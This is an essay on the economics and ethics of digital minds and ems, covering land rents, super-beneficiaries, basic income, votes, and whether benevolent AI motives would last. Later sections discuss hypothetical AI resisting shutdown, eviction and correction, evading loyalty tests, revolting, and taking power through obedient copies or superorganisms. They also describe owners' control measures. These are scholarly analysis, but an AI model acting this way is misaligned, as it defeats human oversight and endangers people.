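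Suppose total income in the earlier example started at 100, with 60 going to workers and 10 to landowners. After labour and capital have grown 1,000-fold, human workers earn 30 in all, and land rent is about 5,000. A tax of 0.6% on that rent would replace the 30 they lost in wages.

If workers had been spending 6 of their 60 on land for their homes, the same plots would now cost about 3,000, so a tax that let them stay would have to raise a hundred times as much as one that only restored their wages. Any fixed payment would soon lose its value in the same way.

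Korinek and Stiglitz defend such transfers on grounds of efficiency as well as fairness. If people could have bought insurance before they knew whether they would become workers or innovators, they would have insured against falling wages, and the winners would now be paying the workers. They admit that a real tax is harder to design, because a government would have to tax the windfall on existing capital without discouraging new investment, and the two are often difficult to tell apart.

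Korinek and Stiglitz then consider AI systems that own property and operate for themselves. At first the systems would bid for silicon and skilled programmers, and most people would gain from trading with them. As the systems grew in number, they would drive up the price of land and energy. Korinek and Stiglitz suggest giving people a "reservation": scarce resources that they may use but may not sell to AI systems. They think the ban on sales may be necessary because people are likely to be less patient than the systems, and because the systems could earn more from the land and so pay more for it. Because energy is used up, people would need a permanent right to a flow of it. The alternative is an income that governments adjust regularly to keep pace with the prices of land and energy. All of this assumes that the AI systems respect property rights.

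### Hanson's reply: people as owners

Hanson argued in 1994 that owners could prosper while wages collapsed. His 2008 article in IEEE Spectrum, *Economics Of The Singularity*, compared the jobs that people do best to high ground beside a rising sea of machine work. While a few of those jobs remain, such as serving rich customers who want a human waiter, they might pay more. If machines take over all of them, most people won't be able to live on their wages. But anyone who owns real estate, or a business that builds or supplies machines, would see that wealth grow "about as fast as the economy grows", and a small part of it should be enough to live on comfortably.

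The economist Bryan Caplan summarized this view in Bet On It's *What the Future Holds* as "Simon for people, Malthus for robots", referring to Julian Simon, an economist who expected growing populations to make people richer. Machines would earn only their upkeep, while people lived well on land, capital and the earnings of the robots they owned. Caplan doubted that this would last, and warned in Econlib (2016) of violent conflict between a huge em population and the few humans who owned most of the wealth.

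Most people today are far from being able to live off what they own. About 60% of income goes to wages, according to the podcast *What remains scarce after AGI* (2026), and the rest goes to the owners of machines, land and companies. Mechanize's *Life after work* argues that full automation would make the world so much richer that even small holdings would pay for a comfortable retirement. Mechanize, which works on automating jobs, has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but it concedes that people who own almost nothing before full automation may live badly or even starve.

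Hanson warned in his article that ems, packed by the billion into skyscrapers, would be "paying astronomical rents that would exclude most humans". He thought people could live comfortably elsewhere, but that depends on how far the high rents spread.

### A shrinking share of a growing total

Owners can become much richer even if their wealth grows more slowly than the economy. Suppose people start with 90% of all capital and digital owners with 10%, and capital earns 100% a year. Digital owners reinvest their entire return, while people spend four-fifths of theirs, so people's capital grows by 20% a year.

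| Year | People's capital | Digital owners' capital | People's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 10 | 90% |
| 5 | 224 | 320 | 41% |
| 10 | 557 | 10,240 | 5% |
| 15 | 1,387 | 327,680 | 0.4% |

After ten years, people are about six times richer, so Hanson is right that they have grown rich, but they hold only about 5% of total wealth. If each group spends the same fraction of its wealth on renting land, each gets land in proportion to its wealth, and people's share of the land also falls from 90% to about 5%. Total wealth has grown 108-fold and the amount of land hasn't changed, so a hectare costs 108 times as much to rent, while people have only about six times as much money to spend on rent.

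The outcome depends heavily on how much people save. If they spent half their return instead of four-fifths, they would still hold 34% of capital after ten years. If they spent a tenth, they would hold 84% and be about 600 times richer. A household with $1 million could easily live on a tenth of its return, spending $100,000 in the first year and nearly twice that in the second. A household with $10,000 and no wages would have only $1,000 to live on in the first year, so it would have to use up its capital just when capital was growing fastest.

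People who did save might still not earn the full return. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (Beren, 2024) points out that no investor today can buy a share of every new company, even within Silicon Valley. Pension funds invest in some of them through a long chain of middlemen, each of whom takes a cut. The fastest-growing firms may not need outside money, just as many early industrialists began with a small loan for one factory and expanded out of profits. An index fund of old companies could earn good returns and still grow more slowly than these firms.

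The example also assumes that returns stay high as digital owners accumulate capital. Trammell's *Capital in the 22nd Century* explains when that would happen. If capital is nearly useless without human workers, fast savers soon drive down the return on everybody's capital and raise wages, so total income from capital falls as a share of the economy. If capital can keep adding value without human workers, returns hold up and the fast savers pull ahead. The table therefore describes an economy that has already automated nearly all its work. Even then, returns couldn't stay high for many decades, because shortages of land and energy would eventually lower them.

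A family that owned its house could refuse every offer and stay there, if the law protected their title and they could pay any tax on the land's new value. Tenants wouldn't have that choice, and neither would the children of owners who had sold.

### What becomes cheap and what stays scarce

Copied minds would make legal advice, medical diagnosis, teaching and software very cheap, because these consist almost entirely of skilled labour. Most manufactured goods would also become cheap once robots ran the factories and mines. Land would become expensive, and so would anything that needs a lot of it, such as houses with gardens and ordinary food. Energy falls in between. Its supply can grow as long as there is somewhere to put solar panels, so its price would depend partly on the price of land.

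Human company would also stay scarce, because people can't be manufactured, but its most likely buyers are other people. Nurses and waiters would therefore be paid mostly out of the human share of wealth, and would spend some of that money on power and goods from digital owners. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* gives a reason to doubt that a preference for human service could keep labour's share of income high: many other goods may also stay scarce and compete for the same spending.

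One household in the example, whose spending grows in line with its wealth, starts by spending 100 a year, with 20 going on the land behind its home and food and 80 on everything else. Ten years later it can spend 619. If other goods have fallen to a tenth of their old price, it can buy the same amount of them as before for 8, which leaves 611 for land. Renting the same land as before would cost 2,160, so the household can rent 28% of it, or somewhat less if every household tries to do the same. By year fifteen the share is about 2%.

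A family might live well on 28% of the land it once used, in a tower block and with a different diet. Living on 2% would require a way to produce food on about a fiftieth of the area farms now need, without using so much energy that the saving disappeared. People would also be safer if digital owners didn't want the same land. Deserts have plenty of sunlight and few farms, and orbit has even more sunlight. If solar panels there became cheaper to run than panels on a wheat field, digital owners could grow far richer than people without bidding up the price of food.

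## Why well-meaning digital minds might claim most resources

Digital minds could wish people well, obey every law and still conclude that most land and energy ought to go to them. Many people might agree. A health service with a limited budget often pays for the treatments that add the most years of healthy life for the money. If a kilowatt-hour supports far more or far better life in a data centre than in a house, similar reasoning would favour using it in the data centre.

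Shulman and Bostrom (2020) developed this argument in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*. They use the term "super-beneficiary" for a being that gets far more well-being from a given resource than a human does. The idea goes back to the philosopher Robert Nozick, who in 1974 imagined a "utility monster" that gains more from every sacrifice than its victims lose. Nozick was attacking utilitarianism, the view that the right action is the one that produces the most total well-being, because it seems to require people to sacrifice themselves to the monster. The philosopher Derek Parfit found it hard to imagine one life millions of times better than the best human life, but he pointed out that a very large number of lives would raise the same problem. Digital minds could become that numerous through copying.

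### How a digital mind could get more from the same resources

The simplest advantage is a lower cost of living, since a digital mind doesn't need a heated house, a car or a doctor. Shulman and Bostrom suppose, for illustration, that the energy that sustains one person for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, which is 120 times as much life. Mathers, in *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, objects that they give little evidence that digital minds will be cheaper to keep than people. The objection is fair for today's hardware. At 83 cents an hour, a chip costs about $7,200 a year to run continuously, while a frugal person in a rich country might get by on $12,000. Hardware would have to become about 70 times cheaper before the ratio reached 120.

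A digital mind could spend money to run faster. If it rented enough hardware, it could experience a thousand years in one, while even a human billionaire can't buy that much extra life. A fast mind gets no more experience from each chip than a slow one, but more chips would always be useful to it.

Digital minds might also enjoy themselves more. Hunger limits how much pleasure people get from food, and boredom spoils most other pleasures. Evolution may also have made pain stronger than pleasure, because a few moments in a fire can stop an animal from ever reproducing again, and no single meal helps it reproduce that much. Engineers could leave out the boredom and make a mind's pleasures as intense as the worst human pains. Mathers worries that a mind that never tired of a pleasure might repeat it forever and do nothing else. He also points out that nobody has a reliable way to compare the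 intensity of pleasures in two different minds. He thinks one of the best proposed solutions implies that every conscious mind has the same maximum intensity of pleasure. A reader replied that comparison would be easier if engineers copied a human brain and altered the copy in small steps.

Some philosophers think well-being consists in getting what one wants. On that view, engineers could make a mind happy with very few resources by giving it a desire for something that is already true, such as that at least fourteen stars exist. Critics might object that satisfying so silly a desire doesn't count as well-being, but engineers could instead make the mind want friendship and knowledge, which a virtual world could provide with few resources. A contented mind like this would have little use for more, so the pressure on resources would come from the number of these minds that somebody could create.

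It is much harder to show that a digital mind could want things more strongly than a person does. Economists infer how strong a preference is from what someone would give up to satisfy it. But doubling the strength of all a person's preferences would leave every choice the same, so we can't tell from choices alone whose preferences are stronger. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge the difficulty, and Mathers complains that they never really argue that digital minds would have stronger preferences than humans.

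Other theories of well-being count achievement, friendship or moral virtue as good in themselves. A digital mind might pursue a project for centuries without losing interest, or keep more friends than a human can. Mathers wonders whether a mind built to excel at one of these goods would have much of the others, which matters if a good life needs a balance of them.

The size of a mind could also matter. If well-being grows more slowly than resource use as minds get larger, a fixed supply of resources produces the most well-being by running vast numbers of tiny minds. If it grows faster, a few giant minds would be best. It would be a coincidence if human-sized minds were the most efficient. Much of the human brain processes fine visual detail, for example, yet blind people are no less aware than anyone else.

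Shulman and Bostrom list rapid copying first among the ways to become a super-beneficiary, but Mathers considers this a mistake. A billion digital minds may have more total well-being than a million people, but that doesn't show that they would get more from the next kilowatt-hour. He is right, and copying doesn't belong on a list of efficiencies, though it does increase the number of individuals who can ask for an equal share.

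### Utilitarians and everyone else

Shulman and Bostrom say that if super-beneficiaries already existed and everybody did what morality requires, a simple utilitarian would have to transfer all resources to them and let humanity die out once people were no longer useful. Neither author recommends this, and they suggest a compromise that reserves a small share of resources for people.

Rejecting utilitarianism doesn't remove the problem. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2026), in *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, start from a principle that many opponents of utilitarianism accept, that anyone who can consciously deliberate about what to do at least as well as a human deserves at least equal rights. If large numbers of AI systems acquire that ability, and their interests conflict with ours, humans would be a minority among equals. The problem is worse for someone who thinks humans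 matter more than animals because of their reason, art and emotional depth, since a digital mind might surpass humans in all of these. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong find it suspiciously self-serving to put the last important threshold just below ourselves.

Insects already pose the same problem. There are about 10^19 insects. If each has a millionth of a human's capacity for pleasure and pain, their interests together weigh as much as those of 10^13 people, about 1,200 times the human population. Almost nobody concludes that we should demolish cities to protect insects. Either people are ignoring a sound argument or one of its premises is false. One of the two authors is tempted to accept that humanity deserves much less priority than it gets, while the other would rather revise any principle that implies this.

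### Basic income and votes

Many governments have considered a basic income, a regular payment to every resident, as a remedy for unemployment caused by AI. Suppose a country of one million people has a fund of $24 billion a year for this, or $24,000 each. A person needs $12,000 a year to live and a digital mind needs $100, again a ratio of 120. The fund stays the same size as digital minds multiply.

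The table compares two rules. One gives every human and digital mind the same amount of money. The other spends each dollar where it buys the most life, so digital minds get $100 each before any human gets anything.

| Digital minds | Equal payment to each individual | People the fund can support if it pays for the cheapest lives first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $24,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 1 million | $12,000 | 1,000,000 |
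| 10 million | $2,182 | 1,000,000 |
| 120 million | $198 | 1,000,000 |
| 180 million | $133 | 500,000 |
| 240 million | $100 | 0 |

If people and digital minds receive equal payments, people with no other income can't survive once there are more than a million digital minds. The digital minds can double in number almost eight more times before the payment falls to what they need to survive. At one doubling a month, that takes about eight months.

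The second rule is better for people at first, because digital minds cost so little that 120 million of them use only half the fund. After that, every 120 additional copies take the money that would have kept one person alive. An official who followed the rule would favor digital minds because $100 would keep one alive for a year but a person for only three days, not out of hostility to people.

Mathers points out that a ban on discrimination doesn't require equal payments. Many countries pay disabled people benefits that others don't receive, and few people consider this unfair. A state could likewise pay each person $12,000 and each digital mind $100. In this example, that would support everyone until there were 120 million digital minds. If their number doubled every month, this would take about seven months longer to reach than the limit under equal payments. After that, the government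 would have to favour people over digital minds with the same moral status, or restrict copying. Taxes on land could enlarge the fund, but when land is scarce, output grows more slowly than the number of workers, so the fund per head would still shrink.

Political control would change hands sooner. If every adult human and every digital mind had a vote, digital minds would have a majority once they outnumbered the adults, and at least two-thirds of the votes once there were two million of them. They could then rewrite the fund's rules and property law. They might do so unselfishly, since voters who cared equally about every individual would have a strong case for spending public money where it buys the most life.

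It might not be clear how many voters there were. Schwitzgebel (2023), in *The Full Rights Dilemma for A.I. Systems of Debatable Personhood*, imagines a mind that splits into a thousand copies on Tuesday and merges again on Wednesday. If every copy gets a vote and a stimulus cheque, the mind can gain votes and money by splitting whenever there is an election or a payment. If the copies have to share one vote and one cheque, any copy that would rather live separately must accept poverty or merge with the others, which might be like dying.

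### Property, community and bargaining power

Most people would say that nobody may take a family's house just because someone else would enjoy it more. Deontological theories, which hold that some actions are wrong even when they do more good than harm, usually agree. Under these theories, giving away your own wealth is generous but optional, and taking other people's is forbidden. Mathers is less sure that they make giving optional. He knows of a paper arguing that contractualism, one branch of deontology, requires as much help for others as utilitarianism does, but he hasn't read it and doubts that contractualism would oblige people to hand everything to super-beneficiaries.

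Property rights help only people who own something. A tenant who lives on a state pension has no house to defend, and the size of her pension depends on how the government divides public money. Property rights also don't settle who should get public land or resources that nobody owns yet, and digital minds could have a strong moral claim to both.

People might instead argue that a community may rightly put its own members first. Governments already do this when they spend more on their own citizens than on poorer foreigners who would benefit more. Shulman and Bostrom warn that people have used similar arguments to defend racial oppression and cruelty to animals. Even if the principle is sound, it may not exclude digital minds. A digital mind that has taught in the local school for ten years belongs to the community more than a stranger overseas does. Schwitzgebel goes further, saying we would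 owe more to humanlike AI systems we had made than to human strangers, much as parents owe more to their own children.

Some contractarian theories, which treat morality as a bargain among parties who each have something to offer, could justify a large share of resources for people while people hold most of the power, but a smaller share once digital minds ran the power stations. Shulman and Bostrom think this approach comes dangerously close to "might makes right", and it gives no guidance to a powerful party that wants to help the weak.

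### Whether to create them at all

People could also choose not to create super-beneficiaries in the first place. The philosopher Jan Narveson wrote that morality is about "making people happy, not making happy people". On this person-affecting view, people have no duty to create a digital mind, however happy it would be, and they have a duty not to create one if doing so would harm people who already exist.

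Shulman and Bostrom reply that a strict version of the view has implausible results, such as giving us no reason to limit climate change for the sake of future generations. Mathers thinks they have conflated two claims. Someone can deny that creating a happy person makes the world better and still accept that an action can be good even if no particular person is better off for it. Policies that limit climate change affect who meets whom and so which children are born, but the harm they prevent is still a reason to adopt them.

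Even if Mathers is right, the person-affecting view protects people only until somebody creates a super-beneficiary. That digital mind would then be an existing individual whose interests count, and it could always benefit from running faster.

Agar (2012), in *Why is it possible to enhance moral status*, makes the most direct case for not creating such beings. He discusses "post-persons", enhanced humans with a higher moral status than ordinary people. Many philosophers already recognise ranks of moral status, in which a rock has none, a sheep has some and a person has more. Agar argues by analogy that something could probably rank above a person, just as a person ranks above a sheep. We may be unable to describe this higher status because we lack the mental powers to understand it.

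Agar assumes that post-persons would take power in an orderly way and treat ordinary people exactly as they deserve, but argues that people would still suffer. We think it acceptable to infect monkeys to cure human diseases, and we give the cure to human patients first. Post-persons might be equally justified in experimenting on us, and we would make good subjects because they would be descended from humans. None of their individual decisions would be wrong, but it would have been a mistake to create "especially morally needy beings" when nobody had a duty to do so.

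In *The Harms of Status Enhancement Could Be Compensated or Outweighed* (2012), Douglas points out that people often mistreat monkeys, so Agar's analogy with monkeys conflicts with his own assumption that post-persons never mistreat anyone. If morality required people to compensate animals fully for any harm, monkeys might be no worse off for sharing the world with us, and people might likewise be no worse off for sharing it with post-persons. Douglas adds that the lives of the new post-persons might be good enough to outweigh the harm. In his example, adding people to a world that has every other kind of animal would make life worse for those animals, but it isn't obvious that adding them would be wrong. *Is Agar biased against 'post-persons'?* (2013) makes the related complaint that Agar's argument favours ordinary persons.

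Douglas shows that Agar hasn't proved that creating post-persons would be wrong from an impartial point of view. But people who would be made worse off may reasonably ask for more than an assurance that others will benefit. The argument about resources also doesn't depend on Agar's claim about higher status, which rests on only three examples. A digital mind with the same moral status as a person could still have the stronger claim to a kilowatt-hour if it got 120 times as much life from that energy.

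### Whether a peaceful decline would be wrong

Some advocates of legal freedom for AI systems say people shouldn't try to prevent every loss of human power. They distinguish violent disempowerment from the peaceful kind, in which people gradually lose most of their share of wealth and authority but nobody kills them, robs them or makes the planet uninhabitable. They think a peaceful decline would wrong nobody. They argue that a child can grow up to become richer and more powerful than her parents' generation, and that it would be unjust to deny a comparable mind the same chance just because it runs on silicon. They accept that AI systems may need restrictions while people learn how the systems behave.

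The landed aristocracy, for example, lost its dominance during the industrial revolution, but many aristocrats did well out of the change because most of the new wealth came from growth and not from their estates. People could likewise hold a small share of a vastly richer world and live better than they do now.

The argument shows that a falling share is not an injustice in itself. In the earlier example of human and digital investors, people grew much richer while their share of capital collapsed, and nobody cheated them. But the price of land rose far faster than their wealth. An aristocrat who lost his fortune could still take a job, and the factory owners who replaced him needed farms too, because they ate the same food. People whose labour was worth less than their food would have no job to fall back on, and a digital majority would not need farms for itself.

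Defining peaceful disempowerment to exclude poverty makes a peaceful outcome good by definition, but gives no reason to expect one. A transition can be orderly and just at every step and still leave people much worse off, as in Agar's example. They could have no complaint about how anyone later treated them and still have had good reason to prevent the change at the start.

### The risk of giving way to systems without interests

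All these claims depend on the digital minds having interests that matter morally. Shulman and Bostrom propose that two beings with the same abilities and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, whatever they are made of. As Mathers notes, someone can accept this and still think that nothing without living neurons is conscious. Applying the principle to a digital mind therefore requires first settling whether it has experiences.

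Schwitzgebel expects engineers to build AI systems before anyone can tell whether those systems deserve the same treatment as humans or have no more experience than a toaster. He describes a fire with six such robots in one room and five people in another, and time to save only one group. If the robots have full rights, rescuers should save them and let the people die. If the robots turned out to feel nothing, five people would have died to save machines.

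The opposite mistake, treating AI systems that are people as property, could be just as serious. Suppose there is a 15% chance that an AI system is a person, and its owner deletes it to free up $10 a month for a streaming subscription. Schwitzgebel compares this to rolling a die for the subscription, knowing that somebody nearby will be killed if it lands on one. If companies ran millions of these systems and they were people, the companies would be enslaving and killing on an enormous scale.

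One could give each system 15% of a person's weight. Rescuers choosing between five people and a group of robots would then save the robots once there were at least 34 of them. In the basic-income example, paying digital minds 15% of the full amount would bring people down to subsistence when there were 6.7 million digital minds instead of one million, a delay of less than three doublings. There would still be an 85% chance that the money was going to systems that couldn't benefit from it, and if the systems were people, they would be getting about a seventh of what they deserved. In a later essay, *Debatable AI Persons*, Schwitzgebel prefers to grant some rights in full and withhold others, but he thinks this would still oppress the systems if they were people.

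The philosopher Jonathan Birch argues that treating a conscious being as an object usually does more harm than treating an object as conscious, which is a reason to err on the side of generosity. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong doubt that the difference is always large. Sedating a patient who may be awake has little downside. Giving most of the world's energy to systems that may feel nothing could deprive people of homes and food, so the case for generosity is weaker when the claims are that large.

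Schwitzgebel would rather avoid the choice. He and the philosopher Mara Garza have proposed that nobody should create an AI system if it is unclear whether it would deserve the same moral consideration as a human. Developers could still build systems that are clearly tools, or systems that are clearly people and have rights from the start. He admits that this could rule out some of the most advanced AI projects until scientists agree on a theory of consciousness, and that the major companies and governments are unlikely to cooperate as much as the proposal would require.

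## Whether good intentions would last

Companies that build digital minds could try to make them want people to keep their homes, land and income. Laws that protect people need police to enforce them, and the police may one day be digital minds. Digital minds that sincerely wished people well would enforce those laws willingly. But engineers would have to get the motives right at the start, and those motives would have to last through billions of copies and many redesigns.

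### A majority built to protect people

Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a supermajority of digital minds that have very good lives and want to preserve an arrangement in which people also do well. These minds would uphold the laws and customs that protect people, and they would design later generations to do the same. Once engineers had one mind they could trust, they could help build this majority by running a billion copies of it. If digital minds had the vote, the copies would vote to keep people's property rights.

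The digital majority would support humans, who cost far more to keep than digital minds do. Shulman and Bostrom compare this to how societies already protect minorities with expensive needs. Their examples include the elderly, the disabled, white rhinos and the British royal family.

The moral objection is that engineers would be choosing what new minds want to secure their agreement. Parents and schools shape children's values too, but mostly by teaching and argument, which a child can resist. Many people would be more uneasy about parents who edited an embryo's genes to make the child respect existing institutions, because the edit would bypass the child's mind and will.

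Shulman and Bostrom give two replies. First, parents who leave an embryo alone get a child with natural inclinations, but a digital mind may have no such default. Programmers have to train it on some objective, so they might as well pick one with good consequences. Second, an engineered child might suffer because the implanted wish conflicts with the rest of her character, for instance if guilt makes her give up her own interests. Engineers might be able to make a digital mind more unified than that, or make its respect for people mild enough that it could still pursue its own interests.

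Both replies work better for trained AI systems than for ems. An em has a natural version, the person whose brain was scanned, and a new wish could conflict with the inclinations it inherited from that person. The reply about defaults also leaves out who gains from the choice. A parent who gave a child a lifelong wish to support the parent would look self-serving, even if the child had no natural desires to replace.

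In their later work, Bostrom and Shulman propose that any AI system able to judge its own creation should be likely to approve of it. They also warn that a developer could engineer even a miserable mind to approve, so the lives of the digital majority would need to be good by some standard other than their own testimony.

### Motives that are wrong from the start

Engineers might mistakenly believe they had built a well-meaning mind. *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) describes how an employer could check an em's loyalty. The employer would save one version, run copies through exhaustive psychological tests and staged situations, and monitor the software as the copies responded. Every later copy of that version would start with the same motives as the copies that passed.

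Suppose testers stage 3,000 temptations to betray people, chosen at random from the kinds the copies might meet, and the copies resist every one. The testers can then be about 95% confident that the true rate of betrayal is below one in 1,000. If a billion copies each met one such temptation, a rate just below that limit would still produce nearly a million betrayals. The copies would also share any flaw, so if the testers never staged the situation that exposes it, all billion could fail at once when that situation arose.

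A digital mind's behaviour is hardest to test where it matters most, when the mind has real control over resources. Nobody can give a mind control of a country's power supply just to see what it would do, and a mind clever enough to recognise a test could behave well until the test was over. Bostrom and Shulman accept that people would have trouble confirming that an AI system was trustworthy even if it was, especially if it could think strategically. They expect that engineers will eventually be able to inspect an AI system's motives directly. But if inspection methods arrived a few years after rapid copying began, any mistake would already have been copied billions of times.

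Copying would help attackers as well. Someone who obtained a copy of a mind could experiment on it in private until they found an argument or input that changed its behaviour, and then use it on every other copy.

### How competition could change motives

Even if the first minds had the right motives, their descendants would compete for hardware. Shulman (2008) explains in *"Evicting" Brain Emulations* that ems who live at subsistence have no savings, so a slightly more productive em can outbid them for the machines they run on. Investors would pay to train one em in a new programming language and then rent out copies of it, which would replace everyone who knew only the old language. The same thing would happen with each useful new skill.

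Caring about people could put digital minds at a disadvantage in this competition if it cost them anything. Suppose all the hardware is in use and digital minds bid for it in regular rounds. Almost all of them spend part of their income on people, but one copy in a million belongs to a lineage (a mind and its descendants) that spends nothing on people and buys more hardware instead. The table shows how long the selfish lineage would take to make up half the population.

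| Advantage of the selfish lineage in each round | Rounds needed | If rounds are monthly | If rounds are daily |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 145 | 12 years | 5 months |
| 1% | 1,388 | 116 years | 3.8 years |
| 0.01% | 138,000 | 11,500 years | 378 years |

Generosity therefore lasts much longer when it takes only a small share of income. In a digital economy thousands of times larger than today's, 0.01% of income might support everyone alive, and selection against paying it would be slow. The example assumes that nobody notices the selfish lineage and that its advantage never changes. It also counts only the payment itself. A mind that cared about people might have to turn down opportunities such as covering farmland with solar panels, which could cost it much more than 0.01% of its income.

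Shulman's 2010 paper also describes changes to an em's software that might make the em more productive but could drive it insane or alter its values. A careful mind would refuse such a change, but a lineage might have to accept it if falling slightly behind meant losing its hardware. Many such changes could produce a population that earlier humans and ems would both have considered worthless.

A well-meaning mind could try to avoid the disadvantage by behaving like its selfish rivals at first, reinvesting all its income and helping people only once growth slowed. This might work for a project that can wait, such as building a university, but not for feeding people, who need to eat every day. The mind would also have to keep its good intentions through years of not acting on them. And it couldn't copy every method its rivals used if some involved fraud or seizing people's land.

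Rival lineages might agree to slow down if the race was making all of them worse off. Ems who hated working without rest, for example, could all accept a limit on hours. Such an agreement offers nothing to a lineage that wants growth for its own sake, because it would have to give up that growth. Everyone else would have to stop that lineage from acquiring hardware or from being created at all.

In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom proposes changing the "fitness function", which determines what kinds of beings multiply. A government might put higher taxes on lineages that abandon their commitment to people, so that they no longer grow faster than lineages that keep it. The policy might have to be global, because a country without such rules could outgrow the others. For the same reason, Shulman doubts that national limits on growth would last.

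### Employers and governments that can edit minds

Other people could change a digital mind's motives much faster than competition would. An operator with access to the mind might reprogram its goals directly, whereas a persuasive book may take months to alter a human's values. Bostrom and Shulman worry about pressure from employers, religious authorities and political movements. An employer might offer work only to minds that agreed to care about nothing except the company. A mind living at subsistence couldn't easily refuse, since it would lose its hardware if it lost its job.

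Governments could edit minds to be loyal to the current rulers, and criminals could edit them for their own purposes. Bostrom and Shulman are particularly concerned that rival factions would respond to each other's loyalty by demanding more loyalty from their own members. Both sides could stop caring about outsiders, even if nobody intended this.

Some of these edits would be very hard to reverse. A mind that has become devoted to a ruler wants to stay devoted, so it will resist anyone who tries to restore its earlier values. It might have consented to the change because it didn't foresee this effect.

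Bostrom and Shulman suggest stricter standards of consent, bans on some kinds of edit, and better computer security. They also suggest saving a mind before each change. The saved version could later wake up, see what the change had done, and approve or veto it. A person with severe depression might want her healthy self to have a similar say over her treatment. The procedure could catch honest mistakes, but an operator who controlled the hardware could leave the saved version switched off. Whether digital minds designed to be benevolent stay that way therefore depends partly on who has access to the machines. Within an afternoon, someone with access could give a majority designed to protect people different goals.

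### Ems that accept deletion

Competition might also favour groups of related ems who were each willing to sacrifice themselves for shared aims. Shulman calls such a group a superorganism. His 2010 paper argues that these groups would be much more productive than ems who cared mainly about their own survival.

One reason is that a worker's performance varies through the day. An employer could save an em at its most alert, run a new copy for each short task, and delete the copy afterwards. Shulman thinks this might increase output severalfold for work that takes less than an hour. An em who wanted to live would try to escape before it was deleted, while a member of a superorganism would accept deletion.

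Superorganisms could also experiment on themselves. They might teach a million copies in different ways, keep the ones that learned best, and delete the rest to make room for the next trial. They could also try software changes that imitate the effects of drugs or brain surgery. Most of these changes would leave the copies impaired or mentally ill, but an occasional success could spread through the whole group.

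Some people might plausibly agree to live like this. Shulman cites a survey that asked philosophers about a machine that destroys a traveller's body and builds an identical copy elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the traveller survives, and slightly fewer thought that she dies. An em who took the first view might regard being deleted and restarted from last night's saved copy as no worse than forgetting an evening. Others might consider it death but accept it for a cause, as some soldiers do. Investors would need only a few willing candidates, because they could copy each one without limit.

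Superorganisms needn't be hostile to people. A group devoted to protecting human property would have the same productivity advantages as one devoted to enlarging itself. But a group willing to sacrifice its members is harder to restrain. Bostrom and Shulman point out that the law deters crime by threatening to punish individuals, which does little to deter a member who doesn't mind being deleted. Courts might have to punish the group by obstructing its aims, or punish whoever created it. A group with members in many countries could also survive a crackdown by any one government.

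To show how dangerous such a group could be in war, Shulman imagines two powers that can each destroy the other with a surprise attack, but the victim's retaliation would kill 90% of the attacker's population. For ordinary individuals, attacking would mean a 90% chance of death. A superorganism could replace its lost members on captured hardware, so it might treat the loss much like its routine deletions.

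### Shulman and Hanson on eviction

Ems who did want to live would create a different problem. In a 2008 essay, Shulman imagines that a Google server farm houses millions of copies of a programmer called Alice. A new programming language replaces the one they know, and copies of another em, Bob, offer to do the work for less. Google is about to evict the Alices, which will kill them. They might submit, or they might use politics or violence to take the capital they need to stay alive. Most other ems expect to lose their places in the same way and might join them.

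Shulman concludes that human investors would probably lose their property unless somebody could make ems obey even when obeying meant death. But if that were possible, somebody could also use an army of obedient ems to take over the world, which would put people's wealth in danger too.

Hanson, who prefers to rely on law rather than shared values, answered the next day in *When Life Is Cheap, Death Is Cheap*. He said that people with ordinary personalities had often lived in societies that accepted slavery, starvation and the killing of unproductive members, and that most of those societies were not totalitarian. Ems might likewise accept being shut down. He also suggested ways for owners to prevent revolts. They could fit ems' bodies with devices to track and disable them, house copies that would become obsolete at the same time on separate sites, and train members of one family in different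 skills so that the family as a whole survived. They could also choose ems who had never revolted in simulations, or have another copy of the same mind shut the em down.

Hanson's history shows that extreme inequality can last without extreme obedience. It is weaker evidence about ems, because many people who submitted to slavery could not realistically have won, whereas the Alices might be maintaining the software that was supposed to disable them. Some of his suggestions also involve testing ems and selecting them for their temperament, a mild form of the control Shulman describes.

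A more humane solution would be to guarantee each em a retirement, perhaps an endless one in a cheap, slow-running virtual world. Hanson mentions this possibility, but he expects that cultures that offered no such guarantees and still had few revolts would have a substantial competitive advantage. Investors who guarded best against revolt might therefore lose business to those who took more risks.

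### How exact copying could keep values steady

For the reasons above, values would probably change quickly, but digital minds also have a way to preserve them that humans lack. Human values pass from one generation to the next through teaching and imitation, and every generation alters them. A computer can copy a file exactly, so a digital mind whose goals were stored as data could keep copies in several places, compare them regularly and repair any that differed.

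Suppose a given bit in each stored copy has a one in 1,000 chance of being wrong when the computer checks it. With five independent copies and a majority rule, an error would get through only if at least three copies had the same bit wrong, which has a chance of about one in 100 million. More copies would reduce that chance further, and storing them on different continents would keep a fire or local war from destroying them all. Random errors could become so rare that only a worldwide disaster or a deliberate act would change the stored goals.

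Shulman's superorganisms could staff a whole state with copies of one saved, carefully tested em, including its officials, soldiers and police. Each copy would work only briefly before a fresh one replaced it, so none would live long enough to develop new loyalties. There could even be one copy to watch each of the other residents. Shulman thinks this would make it easier to form a "singleton", a single authority able to control the whole world. In *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson treats Shulman's paper as a further argument that a single powerful mind will soon rule the world.

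A mind that always restarts from the same saved state can't learn anything lasting. That may be acceptable for a guard, but an engineer restored every morning to what she knew in 2050 would soon be useless. For digital minds to improve their skills and keep their values, designers would have to be able to change skills without affecting values. That would be easy if goals were stored in a separate file. In a copied brain, and perhaps in a trained AI system, goals are probably mixed up with memories and skills. If so, even a perfect backup of an old mind would be little help in predicting what its more capable successor will want.

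The commitment to people would then have to pass from each design to the next. If every redesign had a 99% chance of preserving it, its chance of surviving 100 redesigns would be 37%. If every redesign had a 99.9% chance, the figure would be 90% after 100 redesigns and 37% after 1,000. Designers could do better by waking the original mind to judge the hundredth version, so that small changes didn't accumulate unnoticed. This would work only if the original could understand a mind that might be far more intelligent than itself.

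Even a perfectly preserved goal leaves room for interpretation. Suppose the majority's founding commitment is to protect every human's right to a home. Centuries later, its members must decide whether a simulated house counts as a home, or whether someone who has replaced half her brain with hardware is still human. Their decisions could take away most of what the commitment was meant to protect without changing its wording.

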